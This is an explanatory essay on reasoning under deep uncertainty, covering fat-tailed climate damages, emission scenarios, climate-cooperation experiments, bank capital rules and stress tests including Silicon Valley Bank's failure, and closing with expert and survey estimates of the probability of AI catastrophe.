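William Nordhaus, who developed DICE, objected both to the theorem's assumptions and to Weitzman's figures. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the probability of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He concludes that the loss must be finite, because no society behaves like this.

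Nordhaus also thought that Weitzman had exaggerated the tail of climate sensitivity. Averaging the upper limits of several studies gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, whereas combining independent evidence should narrow the range. Nordhaus used an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to derive an upper limit of about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Even this is an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. He proposed ignoring any sensitivity above 12°C.

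Later evidence supports Nordhaus on this point. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put about a 5% chance on a climate sensitivity above 5°C, whereas Weitzman's average of earlier studies had put that threshold at 7°C. But Weitzman had already answered that even if warming has an upper limit, the possible losses remain almost as open-ended when nobody knows what 10°C of warming would do.

Nordhaus therefore looked for evidence on the losses themselves. He collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that it had fallen by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He concluded that the frequency of collapses fell fast enough with their size to keep the expected loss finite at normal levels of risk aversion. This evidence is useful for studying wars and revolutions in single countries, but weak for a disaster that strikes every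 country at once, when nobody outside can send help. It is also limited because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

His most practical objection is that the theorem does not include any policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they would make the outlook terrible but would not affect the choice between one carbon tax and another.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examined what happens if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. In his simple model, consumption is $1/(1+T)$ after $T$ degrees of warming, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for $T$, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. He then assumed that the value of an extra unit stops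 rising once warming passes some level. With $\eta = 2$, his formulas give these expected values for an extra unit, where 1 is its value today.

| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more weight to moderately high temperatures. Pindyck concluded that the shape of the tail does not by itself determine how strict climate policy should be.

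These figures also support Weitzman. Moving the limit from 6°C to 20°C more than doubles the answer under the fat tail, whereas under the thin tail the limit hardly matters once it is above 10°C. Weitzman had predicted that removing the infinity would leave a large number that depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and no one knows where that cutoff should be.

Pindyck added that a frightening estimate for one catastrophe does not settle how much to spend on preventing it, because society has to compare that catastrophe with others. If society would pay 10% of its income to prevent a climate disaster, considered alone, and the same for each of 11 other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, the total would be 120% of income.

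The disagreement turned out to be narrower than it first appeared. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, granted that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Pindyck made the break-even argument that if warming above 10°C had a significant probability and would clearly be catastrophic, governments should act quickly without waiting for economists to agree on a utility function.

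### Climate models with robust rules

Economists can also drop expected utility from their models. The most common response to deep uncertainty is to run a model many times with different assumptions, but Cai points out that this does not produce a single recommended policy. Some modellers therefore use maximin or minimax regret.

Although maximin is easy to apply to climate policy, it is hard to defend. A planner who considers both the DICE damage curve and Weitzman's steeper one possible will plan as if the steeper one were true, since every policy does worse under it. If the planner then adds a still steeper curve, the plan changes again. In Cai's view, the results are often too conservative.

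Minimax regret takes account of the losses from doing too much as well as too little. David Anthoff and Richard Tol used it in FUND, another climate-economy model, to set a worldwide carbon tax that rises over time. In one standard version of the model, the tax that maximised expected welfare was $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010, or about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But the simulated losses showed signs of a fat tail, so the average might not have been meaningful. Minimising the maximum regret instead gave a tax of between $100 and $170 per tonne of carbon.

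The two rules thus gave similar answers. The fat tail did not justify an enormous tax in this model, because a very high tax also causes large regret in futures where warming turns out to be mild. The largest regret kept growing as Anthoff and Tol ran more simulations, so they minimised a high percentile of regret instead, and the recommended tax ranged from $100 to $170 depending on which percentile they chose. A percentile is a statement about probability, so their method still relied on probabilities. When they focused on average welfare in the worst cases, the recommended tax ranged from $20 to $330.

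### Emission scenarios and the argument over RCP8.5

Future emissions depend on what people decide, partly in response to forecasts. Climate researchers have mostly dealt with this by writing scenarios without probabilities. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are four possible paths for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five accounts of how the world might develop, from a turn towards sustainability to growth driven by fossil fuels, each with its own assumptions about population and income. Modellers use the same scenarios, which lets them compare results.

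In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that if experts did not give probabilities, less knowledgeable readers would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios of the time, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, which do not exist for social development.

The later use of RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways, suggests that Schneider had a point. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100. The pathway's designers took it from the high end of the published scenarios, but many later studies called it "business as usual", as though it were the expected result of no further climate action. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. The pathway generally needed a fivefold increase in coal use by the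 end of the century, while policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3°C of warming.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and considered it useful until mid-century. But fifteen years of agreement are weak evidence about coal use in 2080, and most of the disputed warming comes after 2050. A better reason for keeping a very high pathway is that thawing soils or weakening forests could add carbon that energy forecasts don't include. Researchers who use the pathway for this reason are running a stress test and should not call it business as usual.

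The newest scenario set, which Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues prepared for the next generation of climate model runs, no longer includes emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor. They judge that such emissions have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. The set still includes a high pathway for studying severe outcomes. Calling emissions "implausible" is a rough judgment of probability, which the designers needed to decide where the range should end.

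### Physical storylines

Climate models agree much more about average temperature than about where storms will go, so a local planner may face projections that disagree on whether her region will become wetter or drier. If she averages them, she may prepare for almost no change, even though none of the models predicts that.

Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018) proposed *storylines* instead. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded, or of how a future one plausibly could, with no probability attached. A planner could take the storm that last flooded her town and ask what it would do in a world 2°C warmer. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the same storm might bring roughly 14% more rain. She can check whether the drains could handle it without knowing how often such storms will come, which is where the models' estimates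 differ.

This is narrative reasoning, but more tightly constrained than Kay and King's because the laws of physics rule out many stories. It also lets a planner start from something she knows to be vulnerable and work back to the weather that would make it fail, as the Colorado analysts did with their reservoirs. Shepherd and colleagues also favour it because people respond more readily to events they can picture. The danger, as the Linda experiments show, is that a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. And a planner who has found that her drains would fail still has to decide whether better drains are worth the money, so she needs at least a rough idea of how often such a storm will occur.

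### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The methods so far assume a single decision-maker, but nearly 200 governments share the climate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty affects cooperation. Their participants, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, played a game in groups of ten for real money.

Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. The chips represented emissions cuts, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost money, usually €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, then chose what to contribute. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Ten groups played under each of four conditions.

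| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average proposed target | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it, because players had little incentive to contribute. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after she receives her own €0.05. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to her. The chip is worth €2 to the group, counting the ordinary benefit, but she bears the cost alone. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the others have contributed their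 share, however, her last chip saves her €15.

The same calculation predicts how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before cooperation fails. A chip is worth buying if €15 divided by the width of the range exceeds €0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165, every group suffered the loss. The share of players who kept their pledges fell as the range widened, from 80% to 55% and then 46%.

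The 2014 results for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same games rather than a replication. The players were also students who met once, with equal wealth and small stakes, whereas governments negotiate for decades and differ greatly in what they can afford. The experiments were easier than real negotiations in one respect, because the players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Cooperation failed even though they faced only risk in the narrow sense, where the probabilities are known.

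Better science would help climate cooperation only if it located a tipping point quite precisely, and it might do so too late for anyone to act. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so each country has a reason to join whether or not it knows where the danger begins.

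### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no such penalty. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own contribution. Every five years, each country must submit a new pledge that goes further than its last one. Governments also compare collective progress with the goal every five years in a *global stocktake*, and they completed the first in Dubai in 2023.

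This is a weak form of staged commitment. The trigger is a date, whereas on the Thames it is a measured value, and it obliges a country only to make another pledge. The agreement does not specify what any country must do if the stocktake finds that the world is off course. That looseness is much of the reason nearly every country could sign, including those that would have refused a binding limit.

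The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* of November 2025 estimated that warming this century would be limited to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C if countries fully delivered their current pledges, and would reach 2.8°C under policies already in place. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were between 3°C and 3.5°C. Not all of that improvement is due to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become much cheaper since then, although national targets helped to create the markets in which their prices fell.

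Members of the Paris Agreement were due to submit their pledges for 2035 by February 2025, but only 60 of them, responsible for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced one by the end of September. The United States left the agreement in January 2026. Global emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024. Governments have set a goal, pledged less than it requires and adopted policies that deliver less than they pledged. The Magdeburg students fell short in the same way when they did not know the threshold.

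## Bank regulation by simple rules and stress tests

Banks have far more data than flood planners or climate economists. Large banks keep records of many thousands of borrowers, and by 2004 regulators had agreed to let them use these records to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank or left in it as profit, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In the crisis that began in 2007, dozens of the world's largest banks failed or needed rescuing, although their reported capital was typically well above the minimum.

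Regulators have since relied more on simple limits that ignore most of the data, and on stress tests, in which they calculate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. Both methods require fewer probability estimates.

### Value at risk

*Value at risk* is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small, stated probability over a given period. If $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the level of confidence, it is the smallest $\ell$ for which

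$P(L > \ell) \le 1 - \alpha$.

A one-day value at risk of £10 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure would be the same whether the bank stood to lose £11 million or £1 billion on that day.

The same idea underlies part of the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank capital. The first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes with fixed *risk weights*, such as 100% for a company loan and 50% for a mortgage, and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. A bank therefore needed £8 for a £100 company loan and £4 for a £100 mortgage. The second accord, in 2004, let approved banks estimate for themselves the probability that a borrower would default within a year. They put this estimate into a formula for the capital needed per pound lent:

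$K = LGD\left[N\!\left(\dfrac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\,G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - PD\right]m$.

$PD$ is the probability of default, $LGD$ is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, $R$ measures how strongly defaults move together, and $m$ adjusts for the length of the loan. $N$ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability, and $G$ does the reverse. The 0.999 reflects the target that losses should exceed capital only once in 1,000 years.

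With standard values for the other inputs, the capital requirement on a £100 loan is about £7.40 if the probability of default is 1%, and about £2.40 if it is 0.1%. A few calm years can lower the measured default rate that much without making the next recession any milder.

### Why so much data misled

Banks had many observations, but these covered few crises. Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, estimated in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that a typical model of loan losses used 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and that a model of market losses might use less than five years. Even a million loans, if all were made during the same boom, in effect give a bank evidence from only one boom. A large bank also had to estimate thousands of default probabilities and loss rates, and possibly millions of other values, from these short records.

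Older data helps only up to a point, because the financial system changes. Corporate default rates since 1920 show long quiet periods and sudden bursts of failures. A model that weights every decade equally may adjust slowly when conditions change.

Banks also respond to the way regulators measure them. Under the first Basel accord, a safe company loan and a risky one needed the same capital, so banks had a reason to keep the risky one, which paid more interest. Under the second, they could look for model settings that lowered their capital requirement. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) points out that models can also change the market itself. Traders whose models assumed a bell curve underpriced protection against crashes and sold too much of it, which made the price changes of 2007 and 2008 more violent.

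### Why ignoring information can help

Mervyn King, who distrusts invented probabilities in general, prompted the research by Aikman and colleagues. They explain the advantage of simple rules by splitting a model's average squared prediction error into three parts:

$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$.

Bias is error from a model being too simple to match reality. Variance is error from fitting the model to the chance features of one sample. Noise is error that no model can remove. A complex model usually has less bias but more variance, because it has more values to estimate.

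In their illustration, the true pattern is a smooth curve based on daily temperatures in London over a year, and a forecaster sees only 30 noisy readings. A very flexible curve passes closest to the 30 readings but predicts the rest of the year badly, worse even than a curve too simple to match the true pattern. Similarly, when Haldane and Madouros simulated share prices, the forecaster needed more than 400 years of daily data before the correct form of the model outperformed a much simpler one.

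Aikman and colleagues then tested capital rules on simulated loan losses. They built 100 artificial histories by drawing ten-year blocks at random from records of corporate defaults between 1920 and 2011, and gave their simulated bank a mix of loans typical of four large British banks. When the bank estimated default probabilities from the previous five years, its losses exceeded its capital ten times as often as the formula was designed to allow. Under two simpler systems with fixed risk weights, its losses never exceeded its capital.

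Part of the reason is that the simpler systems required about 50% more capital than the model. But one of them, which based its weights on credit ratings, still did better after the researchers scaled it down to require the same average capital as the model. The model did better only for the riskiest loans, where it required two to three times as much capital as the fixed weights.

The model also improved when the researchers gave it about 20 years of data, or when they set a floor under its default estimates at half the historical average. With the floor, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the simple systems. This supports adding a simple floor to models rather than abandoning them. However, the simulation only rearranges past data, so it cannot show how any of these rules would perform in a new kind of crisis.

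### The leverage ratio against risk weights

The simplest capital rule is the *leverage ratio*, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets and treats every asset alike. Aikman and colleagues compared it with ten other measures, using the balance sheets at the end of 2006 of 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion in assets. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting those that survived only because of substantial government support.

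For each measure, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors. They then scored the measure by subtracting the hit rate (the share of failures it caught) from the false-alarm rate (the share of survivors it wrongly flagged) and halving the result. A perfect measure scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0.

| Measure | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Score |
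|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | −0.20 |
| Wholesale funding | $264 billion | $122 billion | −0.20 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | −0.17 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | −0.11 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.07 |

Wholesale funding is money borrowed from financial institutions and markets, which can disappear faster than ordinary deposits. The net stable funding ratio is a more elaborate measure of this danger that weights each kind of funding and asset separately. The leverage ratio, with a cut-off of 4.15%, correctly flagged 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived.

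Haldane and Madouros had reached a similar result with about 100 large banks, 37 of which failed. The failed banks had an average leverage ratio 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the survivors, a statistically significant difference. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Aikman and colleagues note that banks calculated their 2006 ratios under the first Basel accord, which had only a few risk weights. These results therefore compare a very simple rule with a fairly simple one, and do not show that the banks' internal models failed. The researchers also chose each cut-off using the same banks on which they scored it, which makes every measure look better than it would on new data.

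The ranking also reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure at conventional levels of significance and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may have simpler risks, which are easier to weight correctly. American banks also already had to meet a leverage limit, so those that wanted more risk may have bought riskier assets instead of borrowing more, and the leverage ratio does not measure how risky assets are.

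One measure can also miss a danger that another would reveal, so Aikman and colleagues combined four in a short decision tree. A bank gets a red flag if its leverage ratio is below about 4.1% or its stock-market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank that passes both tests gets a green flag if it has little wholesale funding or if its loans are below 1.4 times its deposits. The tree gave red flags to 82% of the banks that failed, but also to half of those that survived. It did not flag the American bank Wachovia, which had a leverage ratio of 5.6% but large holdings of risky mortgages. On banks held back for testing, such trees performed about as well as a standard statistical regression. A supervisor can explain one of the tree's red flags to a bank's directors in a sentence, which is harder with a regression.

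### Why regulators kept both rules

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires as much capital for safe assets as for risky ones. A bank that must hold £3 of capital for every £100 of assets, whether they are government bonds paying 3% or risky loans paying 8%, has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. The Building Societies Association, which represents British lenders that mostly make mortgages, supported the ratio as a cross-check on risk-weighted capital in its response to the *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, but opposed making it a parallel set of requirements. If banks manage their business to meet the ratio, it may also stop predicting which of them will fail, as may already have happened in the American results.

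Haldane and Madouros accepted this danger and recommended putting the two rules on a more equal footing. Suppose that regulators require capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of total assets. Each rule then limits how far a bank can reduce its capital by gaming the other. Some European banks' models produced average risk weights as low as 5% on mortgages. At that weight, the first rule would require only £0.40 of capital for £100 of mortgages, but the second would require £3. For £100 of company loans with a weight of 100%, the second rule would still require £3, but the first would require £8.

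The third Basel accord, agreed in 2010, includes a leverage ratio of 3% alongside the risk weights. Haldane and Madouros thought this too low, because the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed an additional leverage requirement on the largest banks, partly because they thought it discouraged those banks from holding and trading US government bonds.

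### How a scenario becomes a capital requirement

Regulators can run a stress test without estimating the probability of a crisis. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes a story called the *severely adverse scenario*. In the 2022 story, unemployment rises to 10% in a severe global recession, and commercial property prices fall by 40%. The Federal Reserve (2022) stressed that its scenarios are not forecasts.

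Its staff turn the story into quarterly paths for 28 variables, such as national income, house prices and interest rates. They then use the Federal Reserve's own models, with data supplied by the banks, to calculate each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters. In the 2022 test, the 34 banks had combined projected losses of $612 billion, and their overall capital ratio was projected to fall by 2.7 percentage points to 9.7% (Federal Reserve, 2022).

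Each bank's result determines its *stress capital buffer*, which is the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls by 2.7 points and its planned dividends are 0.5%, its buffer is 3.2%. The basic minimum is 4.5%, so the bank needs capital of 7.7% to avoid limits on its dividends and bonuses. The largest banks must also meet a surcharge.

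The method resembles satisficing because a bank must stay above a fixed standard in a bad future. But the analysts studying the Colorado used 1,200 futures, while the Federal Reserve sets capital requirements using only one. That future has changed little from year to year. Unemployment peaked at exactly 10% in the tests of 2018, 2019, June 2020 and 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022). It is reasonable to test for a severe recession, but a bank that could withstand one can still be vulnerable to other shocks.

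### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

The bonds were unlikely to default, but their value depended on interest rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about 24% of its value if market rates rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, because new bonds pay more. If rates instead fall to 0.5%, it gains about 10%. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly to fight inflation.

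Its 2022 test assumed the opposite, with Treasury rates falling and staying very low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Falling rates were consistent with the scenario's recession, when central banks usually cut rates, but they also made long-term bonds look like protection. The American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* (2022) noted that, by the time the results came out, some actual conditions were already tighter than those in the scenario, in which mortgage rates peaked at 3.8%.

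The main 2023 scenario, published a month before the bank failed, again assumed falling rates. The Federal Reserve also tried out a shock with rising rates, but the American Banker's *Fed rolls out 2023 stress-test scenarios, with wrinkle for biggest banks* (2023) reported that this shock would apply only to the trading operations of the largest banks.

| Test | Interest rates | Banks covered | Affected capital requirements |
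|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 main scenario | Fall | 34 large banks | Yes |
| 2023 main scenario | Fall | Large banks | Yes |
| 2023 exploratory shock | Rise | Trading operations of the largest banks | No |

None of these tests included Silicon Valley Bank. A 2018 law had raised the asset threshold at which the strictest rules normally apply from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its requirements for banks in between. The bank's first official stress test was due in 2024. The Federal Reserve found that under the old rules the bank would have been tested in 2020 and every year after that.

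An earlier test would probably not have revealed the danger in the bonds, because they would have gained value under its scenario. The old rules would still have helped by requiring the bank to run its own tests, including scenarios that fitted its particular weaknesses.

The capital rules also hid much of the problem. Banks can record bonds they intend to hold to maturity at roughly what they paid for them, so a fall in market value does not reduce their capital. Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2022 showed losses of about $15 billion on such bonds, more than the bank's $13.7 billion of core capital. The old rules would have counted losses only on a smaller group of bonds that the bank was prepared to sell. Counting those losses would have lowered its capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum.

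Simple rules did no better. The bank exceeded its minimum leverage ratio every year from 2017 to 2022. It had bought bonds instead of making loans, so its loans were also small compared with its deposits, which looks safe on one of the measures that had worked well in 2006.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The old rules would also have required it to hold about $14 billion more in assets that it could sell quickly, which is about a tenth of the actual and expected withdrawals over those two days.

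### What the official review found

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of the failure that April and called it "a textbook case of mismanagement". According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the review reached four conclusions:

- The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not understand how vulnerable it had become as it grew.
- When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
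- The looser rules after 2018, and a less assertive style of supervision, made their work harder.

The bank did fail its own internal tests of whether it could meet sudden withdrawals. It responded partly by changing the tests' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but left much of the actual risk in place. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Supervisors noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. In the terms used for the Thames, the indicator had passed its threshold, but nobody had committed to a response.

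*A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the think tank American Action Forum, criticizes the review for blaming the 2018 reforms and argues that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises deserve more of the blame. Rising rates caused the losses, but they also hit every other bank, and most survived, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The review acknowledges that stricter rules might not have saved the bank.

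The Federal Reserve review also suggests adding two exercises to the standard test. In a *reverse stress test*, supervisors assume that a bank has failed and work backwards to find what could have caused it. In a "pre-mortem", they write the story of the failure before it happens. Both start from the weaknesses of one bank, much as scenario discovery on the Colorado started from the conditions under which the reservoirs ran low. For Silicon Valley Bank, the obvious stories would have involved rising interest rates and nervous depositors.

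### Wider scenarios and published models

In 2024 the Federal Reserve added scenarios to its usual recession test. It tested banks against rising interest rates with persistent inflation, and the largest banks against the failure of five big hedge funds, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board releases the hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2024). Like the exploratory shock of 2023, the added scenarios did not affect how much capital any bank needed. Supervisors can learn from a bank's poor results in them, but the bank does not automatically have to change.

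The changes since then have mainly concerned how open and predictable the test is. Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should not set requirements with models and scenarios that the public could not comment on. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, so that requirements would change less from year to year. In October it proposed publishing its models in detail and inviting comments on each year's scenarios before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments on its models.

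Publishing the stress-test models lets outsiders find mistakes, and a bank that faces a high capital requirement can reasonably ask how the Federal Reserve calculated it. But a bank that knows the models can choose assets that do well in them, as banks did with risk weights. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, warned of this in 2025. Changing the scenarios from year to year would make the tests harder to game, but it would also make capital requirements less predictable, and the banks were already complaining that the requirements were hard to predict.

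The Bank of England separates the two purposes more clearly, using one kind of stress test to help set capital and exploratory scenarios to learn about less familiar threats. Its 2021 exercise examined how banks and insurers would fare under three 30-year scenarios for climate change and climate policy, and did not use the results to set capital requirements. This separation lets the Bank explore scenarios that are too uncertain to justify a precise capital requirement.

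In a system-wide exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank asked about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, how they would respond to a sudden market shock. It then told them how the others' responses would affect the market and asked again. Some firms had counted on borrowing from banks that did not plan to lend to them. Testing each firm separately would have missed this, because each plan looked workable on its own. In December 2025 the Bank began a second exercise of this kind, on private equity and private lending, where outsiders have much less information about what firms own and owe.

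## Numbers for AI catastrophe and what they rest on

Bank regulators had records of too few crises, and there is no record of any catastrophe caused by AI, yet people in the field regularly put a probability on one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and other leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also thought 10% was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

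According to Axios, people at an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If that is all it means, a government cannot use it the way an insurer uses the frequency of fires. Several groups have tried to produce better estimates.

### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and asked them 172 questions.

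The organisers could not reward correct forecasts of extinction after the event, so they rewarded things they could measure sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Only 29 experts answered this question. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

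Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that a general outlook shaped many of the answers.

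The choice of participants may have mattered too. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out.

The wording of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. When it gave people examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, in the discussion below the institute's announcement. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

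### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
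| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, because a single surprise, faster progress in AI, accounts for all of them. We therefore can't simply multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give odds of about 65 to one in favour of the experts' view.

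The experts' advantage also disappears across the full set of questions, on which they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on carbon capture, for instance. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which was more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. Individual forecasters in either group were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

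The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the results do not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn. A superforecaster now has a reason to raise her estimate of extinction risk if she thought it low because she expected slow progress in AI, but not if she expected powerful AI to remain under control, since a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about whether AI can be controlled.

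### Newer surveys, different catastrophes

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

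AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

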